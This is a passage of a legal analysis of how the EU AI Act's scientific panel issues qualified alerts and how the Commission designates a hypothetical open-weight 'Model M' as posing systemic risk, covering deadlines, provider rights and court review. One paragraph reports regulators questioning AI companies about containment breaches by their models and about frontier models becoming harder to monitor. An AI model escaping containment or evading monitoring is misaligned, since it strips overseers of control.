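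But the majority rule suits some alerts better than others, because the members come from eight fields and only some of them know much about any one danger. If the alert is about M's ability to hack hospital software, perhaps ten members can judge the tests properly, and the other members' votes depend on whether those ten convince them. A committee of specialists with power to send urgent alerts could decide faster, but the Regulation requires a majority of the whole panel.

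The Regulation doesn't fully explain how to calculate the majority. If members resign and the Commission hasn't yet replaced them from its reserve list, the majority should be of those still in office, so 29 votes would be enough with 57 members. The rule is less clear when members can't vote because of a conflict of interest. If ten of 60 members stood aside but still counted towards the total, the alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. If they didn't count, it would need 26. The Secretariat identifies and manages conflicts, so the AI Office has some influence over who takes part.

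### The missing rules of procedure

The panel's rules of procedure are the obvious place to settle these questions. Article 8 requires the panel to adopt these rules by a simple majority and the Secretariat to publish them. The rules must cover voting, "including through silence procedure", and Article 18 lets the panel add more specific steps for alerts.

The panel appears to have no public rules of procedure as of early December 2026, six months after the Commission announced the panel's members. Uuk reports that, of the Act's other two advisory bodies, the Advisory Forum adopted its rules on 16 November and the AI Board endorsed new ones two days later.

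The panel can probably still send an alert without further procedures, because Article 18 sets the required majority and makes those procedures optional. But nobody outside the panel knows how members would cast their votes, how long they would have, or whether silence would count as agreement.

In a silence procedure, someone circulates a draft with a deadline, and the draft passes unless members object. EU bodies often use this for routine decisions. For alerts, the result could depend on how the rules count members who don't reply. Suppose 18 members support an alert, four object and 38 say nothing. The alert has 56 votes if silence counts as consent, but otherwise it has 18 and fails.

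Silent approval would help a panel of busy volunteers and stop inattention from blocking a warning. The provider would object that the Regulation requires a "decision" by a majority, and that 38 members who may never have opened the email have not made one. The Commission's stated reason for the majority gives this objection some force. The panel could avoid the dispute by using the silence procedure for small matters, such as correcting a figure, and requiring 31 explicit votes for the alert itself.

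The Secretariat proposes these rules and has to agree to the final version, so the AI Office can refuse any rule it dislikes. If the panel's members wanted a deadline for appointing rapporteurs, for example, they would need the consent of the Secretariat, which the deadline would bind. But the AI Office can't impose a rule that a majority of the panel rejects, such as a return to the qualified majority.

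### Sending, correcting and withdrawing an alert

After the vote, the panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface that the AI Office must provide. Under Article 18(3), the interface must let users send, correct, modify and withdraw alerts, and close them if the AI Office decides to take no action. Once the AI Office considers an alert complete, it has two weeks to decide what to do.

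Being able to correct an alert is useful because compute estimates and benchmark scores are often revised. If M's provider showed that the panel had counted some parameters twice, the panel could change the figure and keep the rest of its case. If the corrected evidence no longer gave reason for suspicion, the panel could withdraw the alert, which would be fairer to the provider than leaving it open.

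The Regulation doesn't specify who can change or withdraw an alert. Since 31 members adopted the alert, the natural rule is to require 31 to agree before withdrawing it or changing its substance. Otherwise one member with access to the interface could undo the panel's decision, perhaps under pressure from a company. The Regulation makes the problem slightly worse by referring to a "requesting member" who has to answer the AI Office's questions about an alert, as if it belonged to one person. The panel should name that person when it votes and decide what they may change without consulting the others.

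### Whether the public would know

The Regulation doesn't clearly require or forbid the Secretariat to publish alerts. Article 12 requires the panel to work transparently and the Secretariat to publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. An alert could count as an opinion because it is the panel's reasoned view of a model.

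Article 12 probably doesn't cover alerts. The European Commission's call mentions alerts separately in the phrase "recommendations, opinions or qualified alerts", then lists only opinions and recommendations for publication. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to add alerts to that list, with the names of the model and provider removed, and to publish a summary of what the AI Office decided about each one. The final text includes neither change.

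There are good reasons to keep some alerts private, at least for a while. A detailed description of how M breaks into hospital software would help other people do the same, and a provider shouldn't lose customers over a suspicion that may be wrong. Neither reason applies to disclosing only that the panel has sent an alert, or to publishing a summary after the provider has fixed the problem.

Anyone in the EU can request a copy of an alert under Regulation 1049/2001, the general law on access to the EU institutions' documents. The Commission could refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or a continuing investigation, unless an overriding public interest justified it. But people need some reason to think an alert exists before they ask for it, so the panel may already have sent one without the public knowing. A panel member who disclosed an alert could be dismissed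 if the Commission considered its existence confidential.

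## From alert to designation decision

Under Article 19 of Implementing Regulation 2025/454, the AI Office must respond to an alert by either launching a measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act or closing the alert. Those articles cover requests for information, evaluations, and requests that a provider change or withdraw its model. They don't cover designation, which the Commission decides under Article 52. An alert can still lead to designation, but that decision is separate from the Office's response and has no deadline, while the response does.

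### The two-week response

The AI Office has two weeks to decide from the day it receives a complete alert. As with the panel's requests for documents, it can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the two weeks start again in full once the panel has answered. The European Commission's Regulation does not limit the number of requests. An alert that contains everything Article 90(3) requires can still be incomplete, because the Office can ask for anything that would help to substantiate it. The Office could therefore extend the two weeks to two months by making four reasonable-looking requests in succession. The panel can best avoid this by sending its test logs, code and calculations with the alert, so that there is little left to ask for.

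The Office has two weeks to decide how to respond, but it doesn't have to complete its response in that time. It can meet the deadline by choosing a short request for information on the last day, however long the provider takes to reply. Article 19 also doesn't set a deadline for closing an alert once the Office has launched a measure, so the alert could stay open indefinitely.

Before launching a measure, the Office must inform the AI Board. The Secretariat must then consult the panel's chair and appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on the measure. Members still preparing an alert have no such guarantee, so the panel's role is more secure once the Office has agreed to act. The three advisers don't have to have written the alert, and there is no deadline for appointing them, though they will be of little use unless they start before the Commission adopts the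 measure.

### Whether talking to the provider is enough

In its answers to questions about enforcement, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The Office may use its formal powers if these dialogues aren't sufficient. This approach is not fully consistent with Article 19, which provides only for formal measures or closure.

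Articles 91 to 93 allow the Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the formal step, so the Office could argue that an invitation to one is a measure under those articles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs evaluations and fines, gives this some support because it lists these invitations, along with requests for information, among the investigative actions that restart the five-year period in which the Commission can fine a provider. But Article 91 describes the dialogue as something that happens before a request, so on a strict reading it is only preparation for a measure. The informal dialogues have no basis in Articles 91 to 93. If the Office wanted only to talk to the provider informally, it would have to close the alert. It can avoid this by sending a short request for information and talking to the provider while it waits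 for the reply.

### Requests for information

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

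This power to request information works better for models that already have systemic-risk status than for models the Commission might designate. Model M's provider may have no documentation to hand over because of the open-source exemption. Any other information the Commission requests must be relevant to compliance, and the provider has few duties to comply with. The Commission could ask for M's training compute, which determines whether the provider should have notified the Commission. It is less clear whether the Commission could ask how many end-users M has, because that number is relevant to designation but not to any of the provider's current duties.

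The Commission could reply that Article 90(2) lets it use its powers after an alert "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which includes whether M should have systemic-risk status. The provider would say that Article 91 still sets the limits of the power. The panel could help here, because Article 91(3) also covers information that the panel needs for its own tasks, whether or not it concerns compliance. A rapporteur with the support of 20 members could therefore ask the Commission to obtain the user numbers. (Article 91(3) refers to the panel's tasks under Article 68(2), which is actually about how the Commission chooses experts. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 refers to the right paragraph, Article 68(3).)

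The AI Office has already used this power without any publicly known alert. Its first formal requests, in August 2026, included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports. In the autumn it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every containment breach by their models, whether the breaches had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

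These cases suggest that an alert could easily produce nothing but questions for its first two or three months. Euronews reported on the inquiry on 14 October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, more than seven weeks later, the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal proceedings as early as December.

### Evaluations

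The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, but it must first consult the Board, not just inform it. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can use an evaluation to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, if requests for information haven't produced enough. It can also use one to investigate the systemic risks of models "with systemic risk", particularly after an alert on the risk ground.

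The power to investigate systemic risks covers only models with systemic-risk status, which M doesn't have until the Commission designates it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Office can evaluate a model directly when the panel issues an alert about systemic risks. That is right for models that already have the status, but too broad for a model like M.

The result is partly circular, because the Office may need an evaluation to support a designation but may not be allowed to evaluate the model until it is designated. For a closed model below the compute threshold, the Office would probably have to request information first, find the reply insufficient, and then evaluate whether the provider has complied with its duties. Alternatively, it could argue that the model already has systemic-risk status by law because its capabilities match those of the best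 models, but the evaluation is supposed to establish whether they do. The problem is much smaller for M, since the Office can download the weights and run its own tests without using Article 92.

The detailed rules are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission must specify in its decision what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have.

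In a formal evaluation, the Commission gets much broader access to a closed model than the paid access panel members have. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the tests. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's access, because the company could otherwise read the test questions and train the model on them before the next evaluation.

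The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It normally has to find them through an open call or public procurement, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, so the panel is probably its quickest source of evaluators. The experts must be independent of AI providers, and the Commission has to take into account any contracts they had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rules on panel membership cover only the member's term. A contract with an AI company that ended in May 2026 wouldn't have kept someone off the panel in June, but it would count against them for an evaluation in March 2027, though it wouldn't automatically disqualify them.

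A panel member who helped write the alert may not be the best person to evaluate the model. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert's appointment, and would surely question the objectivity of someone who had voted for the alert. The Commission can end the appointment over such objections only if they prove "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, so most would fail. Choosing members who didn't work on the alert would still be simpler.

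These experts are separate from the outside evaluators whom providers of systemic-risk models bring in to test them. The AI Office is developing a way to score those evaluators' qualifications and independence, and discussed it with 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Requested measures

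The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three things that the Commission can request of a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties and the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative;
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level;
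- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

If a provider refuses the Commission's request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its global annual turnover.

The first item leaves out Article 55, so the Commission can't use it to make a provider carry out its systemic-risk duties. The Commission would instead have to request mitigation after an evaluation, or fine the provider for the breach. The third item, the harshest, doesn't expressly require an evaluation or even systemic-risk status. Read literally, it would let the Commission request M's withdrawal without designating M. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a court would expect strong evidence before accepting a product's removal from the market.

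Withdrawing M would also achieve less than withdrawing a closed model. M's provider could delete the weights from its own page, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded them. Article 93 covers requests to providers, so the Commission couldn't use it against a company that only hosts M.

The provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. M's provider couldn't use this option before designation.

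Designation would also give the Commission a stronger basis for acting quickly. Under Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that there is a good case on first examination. Suppose M can break into a hospital billing program. While M is undesignated, its provider has no duty under the Act to assess or mitigate that danger, so it is hard to see what the provider has infringed. After designation, failing to address the danger could breach Article 55.

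### The designation decision

The Commission doesn't have to use any of the powers in Articles 91 to 93 before it designates a model under Article 52(4). If the panel's evidence and the Commission's own tests are enough, it can designate the model after hearing the provider. It must give reasons, as for any decision that adversely affects a company.

In its answers on AI agents (AI that can take actions as well as produce text), the European Commission wrote that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designation. This would help the Commission designate M based on the hospital tests, in which M worked through a long task by itself. But the Commission also called its thinking on agents preliminary, and the statement doesn't bind it.

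There is little guidance on how the Commission decides whether to designate a model, because it has de-prioritised the rules on the criteria for designation. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that its priorities for 2026 instead included procedural rules for general-purpose models. The Commission adopted these in July as Regulation 2026/1755, but they cover only evaluations and fines. Designation therefore has hardly any rules of its own, although it may change a company's duties more than anything else in this procedure. The Commission has no deadline for deciding and doesn't need to consult the Board. After an alert, the European Commission's text of Article 90 requires the AI Office to inform the Board of any measure under Articles 91 to 94, but designation isn't one of those measures.

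The Act also has no grace period after designation, so M's provider would have the duties as soon as the Commission notified it. The Commission could reasonably wait before enforcing them, though. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a very large platform has four months after notification before the extra duties apply.

The public list that Article 52(6) requires should include every model with systemic-risk status, whether its provider notified the Commission or the Commission designated it. The article doesn't set a date for publishing the first version or for adding a model, and it doesn't specify what details to include. Trade secrets could justify leaving out a model that a provider has notified but not yet announced. Leaving out M would be harder to justify, since anyone can download it. M's status would depend on the designation decision, whether or not the list included it.

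### Closing the alert and designating anyway

The Commission can probably designate a model even after the AI Office has closed the alert about it. If the Office tested M's public weights within the two weeks and got the same results as the panel, it might not need more information from the provider or a formal evaluation, and it might think it too early to request mitigation. Read literally, Article 19 would then require the Office to close the alert even though it agreed with the panel, but the Commission could still designate M the next day.

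Article 52(4) doesn't require the alert to be open at the time of designation, and the Commission can also act ex officio. Article 19 is part of an implementing regulation, which can't take away a power that the Act gives the Commission.

Closing an alert shows only that the Office decided not to launch a measure. A provider that took closure to mean the Office had accepted that the model posed no systemic risk would have a stronger argument if the Office had told it that the panel's evidence was weak and the Commission then designated the model on the same evidence. The Commission would then have to explain why it had changed its mind.

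Article 19 probably leaves out designation because its drafters expected the Office to investigate first and the Commission to designate afterwards. That order suits a closed model, where the panel's evidence is likely to be incomplete. For an open-weight model, the simplest solution is to send the provider a narrow request, such as for M's current number of registered users, and designate M once the answer arrives. The request keeps the alert open and obliges the Secretariat to appoint the three advisers. If the Office closes the alert instead, the panel has no formal role in later steps.

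### Model M's timeline

Suppose the panel tested M in early 2027. It found that M was about three months behind the best closed model and could break into the hospital program. It sent an alert on both grounds. The dates below are invented, but the deadlines are real:

| Date in 2027 | Step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The panel sends the alert | None |
| 24 February | The AI Office asks how the panel ran the hospital tests | Any time before the Office decides |
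| 1 March | The panel answers, which completes the alert | None |
| 12 March | The Office informs the Board | Before it launches a measure |
| 15 March | The Office decides to request information | Two weeks from the complete alert |
| Mid-March | The Secretariat appoints three panel members as advisers | None |
| 12 April | M's provider replies | Set by the Commission in its request |
| April and May | The Office studies the reply and tests M | None |
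| 1 June | The Commission designates M | None |
| Later | The Commission adds M to the public list | None |

Without the question on 24 February, the Office would have had to decide by 1 March. According to Uuk, the Board's next meeting is due in early March, but the Office wouldn't have to wait for it, because the rules don't require the Office to inform the Board at a meeting.

The provider could ask for more time to reply. Under Regulation 2026/1755, it must give reasons before the deadline expires, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. An extra month would probably push the designation into July.

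The authorities face a legal deadline for only the first 14 of the 92 days between the complete alert and the designation, so the other 78 could as easily be 200. M falls further behind the best closed model while the Commission considers its case. If M was three months behind on 1 March, it would be about six months behind on 1 June, and a strong case for designation would have become uncertain.

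The EU courts generally judge a decision on the facts at the time the Commission adopted it, so the Commission couldn't safely rely on how M compared with other models in March. The evidence about the hospital program would be less likely to go out of date, because M could still break in unless someone had fixed the program. The panel therefore has a practical reason to include evidence of a concrete risk, even if M's general capabilities are enough to justify the alert.

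### No known designations

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission has not announced the designation of any model, and it doesn't appear to have published the list. In August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) described the start of enforcement and the panel's first meeting but mentioned neither a designation nor the list. The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting refers to the AI Office's "first enforcement actions" but doesn't mention a designation or an alert.

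Some models must still have systemic-risk status, since that status doesn't depend on a designation or on the list. The AI Office evidently has some idea which models these are, because it sent their providers extra questions in August.

Without a public list, the panel can't easily tell whether a provider has failed to notify the Commission. If the panel found a model that had clearly taken more than 10^25 operations to train, it would have to ask the AI Office whether it already knew about the model, or send an alert that might be unnecessary. The duty to publish the list has applied since 2 August 2025, and trade secrets hardly justify having no list after 16 months.

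## Providers' rights before and after designation

If the Commission designates Model M, the provider must write two sets of documentation and take on four new duties at once. The provider will want to answer the case for designation beforehand, and to go to court if the Commission designates the model anyway. The AI Act has no detailed procedure for either. Most of the provider's rights come from a 2019 law on product checks, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the EU treaties.

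### While the alert is open

Neither the panel nor the AI Office has to tell a provider about an alert. The European Commission's text of Article 90 mentions the provider only when it requires the panel to give the provider's point of contact. Presumably the legislators expected the Office to use that contact, but they didn't require it to. The Commission's rules on the panel's procedure don't give the provider a right to read the alert or reply to it.

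M's provider would therefore probably first learn of the matter when the request for information arrived in mid-March 2027, about a month after the panel sent its alert. The Commission has to state the purpose of the request, but not necessarily what prompted it. A provider that suspected an alert could ask for a copy, as anyone in the EU can, but the Commission could refuse.

The reasons for this secrecy are that an alert is not itself a decision and that a provider with advance notice could tune a closed model to do badly on the panel's tests. But the provider could often quickly correct a mistake, such as double-counted parameters. The panel could catch some of these mistakes by asking the provider about a particular figure before it votes.

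### The right to comment before a decision

Article 41 of the Charter applies once the Commission plans to designate a model, because designation is an individual measure that would adversely affect the provider by placing binding duties on it. The Commission must hear the provider before designating the model, give reasons for its decision, and let the provider see its file, apart from confidential material. The EU courts enforce the right to be heard even where the law in question doesn't mention it.

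According to Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), Article 94 of the Act applies Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) to providers "mutatis mutandis", meaning with any necessary changes. National authorities use that regulation to check products and, if necessary, withdraw or recall them. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, decision or order. It must send the decision to the company without delay and explain the available remedies and their time limits. Before deciding, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to comment.

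The Commission could argue that Article 94 doesn't cover designation, because the article is in the part of the Act on investigation and enforcement, while designation is in Chapter V. Recital 164, which explains Article 94, mentions requests for information, evaluations and requested measures. But Article 94 isn't limited to the powers in the surrounding articles, and the phrase "any measure, decision or order" is very broad. If the Commission won the argument, the Charter would still require a reasonable period for comment, and a court might well treat ten working days as a guide.

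Read literally, Article 90's reference to "any measure according to Articles 91 to 94" also covers requests for information, so the Office would have to hear the provider before asking it a question. Allowing ten working days for this would use up the two weeks that the Office has to decide on a complete alert. A court could easily avoid this result by relying on the words "mutatis mutandis", since a company doesn't need a hearing before the Office asks for its side of the story.

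An authority can skip the hearing when health, safety or another public interest makes the matter too urgent to wait. It must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review what it did. Such urgency would rarely justify designating a model without notice, because designation does not remove any danger by itself. M might be an exception, because the Commission would struggle to justify interim measures before designation. If M were already breaking into hospitals' billing systems, the Commission could designate it, order interim measures if the provider did nothing, and hear the provider afterwards.

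The provider can't make much use of its right to comment unless it knows what the evidence is. If the Commission relies on the hospital tests, it must give M's provider enough detail to challenge them, such as the number of attempts, the software around the model and what counted as a successful break-in. It doesn't necessarily have to hand over the alert, so if it repeated the tests and relied only on its own results, the provider might never see what the panel wrote.

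### The fuller safeguards for fines

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives providers more rights, but only in proceedings that may end in a fine. The European Commission limits the regulation in its first article to those proceedings and to evaluations. A comparison with designation shows how much is missing:

| Safeguard | Proceedings that may end in a fine | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | At least 21 days | Probably at least ten working days |
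| Length of comments | Up to 50 pages, plus annexes | No rule |
| Documents the Commission cites | The provider receives them, with secrets redacted | The provider must learn the evidence against it |
| Rest of the file | Outside advisers can normally read it unredacted | No set procedure |
| Time limit for the Commission | Five years from the conduct, or ten at most if the Commission keeps investigating | None |

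The Commission's first draft would have given providers only 14 days to comment, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Without public holidays, that is ten working days, the minimum under Article 18. The final text gives providers a week more than that minimum.

Access for outside advisers is the most valuable of these safeguards. The provider gives the Commission the names of lawyers, economists and technical experts who aren't its employees. They can read the file without redactions but can't tell their client what is in it. This lets someone on the provider's side check confidential evidence from another company.

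That problem is likely to arise in designations. If the Commission relied on user figures from the companies that host M, which may compete with M's provider or each other, the hosts would want the figures kept secret and the provider would want to check them for double counting. There is a procedure for this in fine cases, but in a designation the Commission would have to invent one or give the provider a total that the provider couldn't check.

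Even in cases that could lead to a fine, the provider's right of access doesn't cover the panel's internal documents and correspondence, and an alert is arguably correspondence between the panel and the AI Office. But the provider is entitled to every document that the Commission mentions in its preliminary findings, so if the Commission mentions the alert there, the provider is probably entitled to a redacted copy.

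A provider facing designation could argue by analogy that it should get all the safeguards that apply to fines, since the Charter protects it in both cases. The analogy is reasonable for access to evidence but weaker for the other safeguards, because a fine punishes past conduct while designation only sets duties for the future. A limitation period would make no sense for designation, since the Commission is assessing what a model can do now.

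Two of the regulation's general provisions seem to help in designation cases, but a provider couldn't safely rely on them. One requires the Commission to consider the right to be heard whenever it sets a time limit under the AI Act, and the other lets it extend the limit if the provider gives good reasons in time. Both refer to the Act as a whole, but the Commission adopted the regulation under powers that cover only evaluations and fines.

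### Arguing against the compute threshold

A provider whose model is over the compute threshold can contest the model's systemic-risk status when it notifies the Commission. Under Article 52(2), it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. Under Article 52(3), the Commission rejects the arguments if they aren't sufficiently substantiated and the provider hasn't shown that the model is an exception. The Commission has no deadline for answering.

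A provider with a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which is over the threshold but far behind today's best models, would have a good case. A provider could also argue that its model is good only at something harmless, though it would have to explain why so much general training hadn't produced other skills.

A provider may have to notify before the large pre-training run, when there is no model to test, so it can describe its training data and plans but can't show benchmark results. A provider that never notified can't attach its arguments to a notification, so it would have to make them when the Commission proposed to designate the model under Article 52(1).

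M is below the threshold, so its provider can't use Article 52(2). The provider doesn't need it, because the Commission has to make the case for designation.

### What ByteDance had to show

The EU courts don't appear to have ruled on Article 52(2) yet, but they have interpreted very similar wording in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 competition rules for the largest online platforms. Under that law, the Commission can designate a platform company as a "gatekeeper", which brings extra duties. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it has either at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, and also runs a service with at least 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. It may rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", it isn't a gatekeeper.

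ByteDance, which owns TikTok, contested its designation, and the chronology in the General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) shows how quick the process was. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and received its preliminary views on 26 July. It replied on 2 August, and the Commission designated it on 5 September. ByteDance then challenged the decision in the General Court, which hears such cases before any appeal to the Court of Justice.

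ByteDance accepted that it met the numerical thresholds, with 125 million end-users in the EU in 2022. It argued that its market value came mostly from China, that TikTok's users also used other platforms, and that TikTok was a challenger to Facebook and Instagram. The General Court rejected each argument, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* (2024). TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but by the time of the decision it had half as many EU users as Facebook, and rivals' copies of its format hadn't stopped its growth. The judges found some errors in the Commission's assessment, but none that affected the result. They also rejected the complaint that the Commission had breached ByteDance's rights of defence.

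The General Court required the arguments to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions were in question. ByteDance had wanted a lower standard, under which doubts would be enough to make the Commission investigate further. The judges were more flexible about the kind of evidence, noting that numerical and qualitative arguments may be impossible to separate because companies often use figures to support a qualitative point.

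ByteDance appealed, and 15 judges heard the case in May (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). On 15 October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an Advocate General (an adviser whose opinions don't bind the Court), proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi kept the General Court's standard but restated it. Under his version, arguments to rebut the presumption must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", and the Commission can't reject arguments that meet this standard without opening a market investigation. Biondi also thought that a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. The opinion covers only part of the appeal, and the Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

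If the courts applied this legal test under the AI Act, a provider would need more than one favourable benchmark. Its case would have an obvious weakness if it relied on a low score on a benchmark that the best models have saturated, or on a score it could have lowered on purpose. Results from several benchmarks, run by outsiders using the AI Office's own method, would be much harder to dismiss.

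The AI Act may be harsher than the Digital Markets Act in one respect. Under the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper candidate whose arguments reach a high degree of plausibility gets an investigation in which it can try to prove its case. Article 52 of the AI Act has no such stage, so the provider must "demonstrate" that there is no systemic risk, and the model keeps its status if the Commission is not persuaded. A provider with strong but inconclusive evidence could point out that Article 52(3) lets the Commission reject arguments only when they are both insufficiently substantiated and inconclusive. It is unclear what the Commission must do with arguments that have only one of these flaws.

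Biondi's view on timing would cause more problems under the AI Act. TikTok had existed for years when ByteDance notified, while an AI developer may have to notify before it has trained the model. If providers had to submit all their evidence then, the right to rebut would be nearly useless to those that notified on time. A court would have good reason to let providers add test results once the model exists.

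### Later rulings on gatekeepers

In June 2026 a company partly won a challenge to its designation for the first time. The General Court annulled Meta's designation as a gatekeeper for its classified-ads service, Marketplace, but upheld it for Messenger (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper*, 2026). As with ByteDance, the Commission had rejected Meta's arguments without a market investigation (General Court, *Case T-1078/23*, 2026). The Commission lost on Marketplace because it hadn't sufficiently shown that the service was an important gateway. A main reason, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*, was that the Commission's way of identifying business users no longer worked after Meta changed the platform in 2023.

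This helps M's provider, since M's business users are a large part of the case against it. If the provider closed 2,500 dormant accounts in April 2027, M would have 9,500 registered business users when the Commission decided on 1 June, below the Annex XIII figure. The Commission could reply that the accounts existed all year and that the provider closed them to escape designation, but it would have to address the lower number in its decision and couldn't just repeat the March one.

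Apple did worse than Meta. In July the General Court upheld its designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and iOS, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The court also found Apple's challenges over iMessage, which the Commission had decided not to designate, inadmissible. In September Opera failed to have a competitor's browser, Microsoft Edge, designated as a gatekeeper, according to Stanciuc's *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (2026).

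### Reassessment after six months

After designation, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess the model. Under Article 52(5), the request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The provider must wait at least six months after designation before asking, and at least another six months if the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation. The Commission must take the request into account, but it can decline to reassess and has no deadline.

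M's provider could make its first request on 1 December 2027. M was about six months behind the best closed model on the day of designation, and by then it would be about a year behind. The wider gap would be a new reason and should be easy to document. If the hospitals' software supplier had also fixed the billing program, most of the case for designation would no longer hold. The Commission might still cite M's business users, especially if their number had grown.

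The reasons for a reassessment must be new, so the provider can't use one to argue that the Commission was wrong in June. If the provider discovered in September that the panel had miscounted M's break-ins, that would be new evidence of an old fact, and the provider would need to raise it in court.

Article 52(5) gives providers an express right to request reassessment only for models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4). A provider has no such right if its model has the status because of its compute, or if the Commission designated the model under Article 52(1) without having been notified of it. This matters because old models over the compute threshold are the most likely to have fallen far behind the most advanced ones. Their providers can still write to the Commission, but this provision doesn't require the Commission to consider the letter.

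### Annulment

The EU's Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can ask the court to annul a decision addressed to it. It must show that the Commission lacked the power to make the decision, broke an essential procedural rule, got the law wrong or misused its powers. The company has two months from notification to apply, and the court's rules add ten days for distance.

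M's provider would therefore have until 11 August 2027 to challenge the designation. If it missed that date, the designation would become final, and the provider generally couldn't contest it if the Commission tried to fine it for breaking the new duties. A small developer that had never dealt with EU law might easily not know this, but Article 18 would require the Commission to tell it about the remedy and the time limit.

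The provider's strongest argument would probably be that a model six months behind the best one isn't "equivalent" to it. Whether it is equivalent is a question of law as well as fact, and judges decide questions of law for themselves. They tend to defer more to the Commission on technical assessments, such as how to weigh one benchmark against another, though they check that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion. A complaint about an error in the hearing would succeed only if the decision might have been different without that error.

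Going to court doesn't suspend the new duties. The provider could ask for interim relief, but it would have to show serious and irreparable harm, and the courts rarely count financial losses that a company could recover or absorb. ByteDance was refused interim relief in February 2024, according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation*. The court did expedite the trial, because the issues were new and the case was urgent for ByteDance's business.

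| Date | Event in M's case |
|---|---|
| 4 May 2027 | The Commission sends the provider its preliminary view and the evidence |
| 25 May 2027 | The provider's comments are due |
| 1 June 2027 | The Commission designates M and notifies the provider |
| 11 August 2027 | Last day to ask for annulment |
| 1 December 2027 | First day to ask for reassessment |
| April 2028 | Judgment, if the case moves as fast as ByteDance's |
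| Early 2030 | Judgment, if it moves as slowly as Meta's |

The Commission chose the 21-day comment period in May, which contains slightly more than ten working days even after excluding public holidays. The last two dates assume that the time from designation to judgment matches the two gatekeeper cases, a little over ten months for ByteDance and nearly 33 for Meta. By April 2028, M would be about 16 months behind the frontier. Either side could appeal the judgment on points of law within two months and ten days.

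If M's provider won, the designation would be void, but the Commission could start again and correct the mistake. The provider would have spent a year or more on work it wasn't required to do, though some of it, such as testing the model for dangerous skills, might have been worth doing anyway.

### Court review of fines

The court has more power over fines than over designations. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. If M's provider had a turnover of €40 million, the Commission could in theory fine it more than a third of its turnover, although the fine must be proportionate.

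The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first send the provider preliminary findings and hear its response. The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them, so appealing carries some risk. If a provider challenges a designation, the court can only annul the decision or leave it standing.

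### Trade secrets

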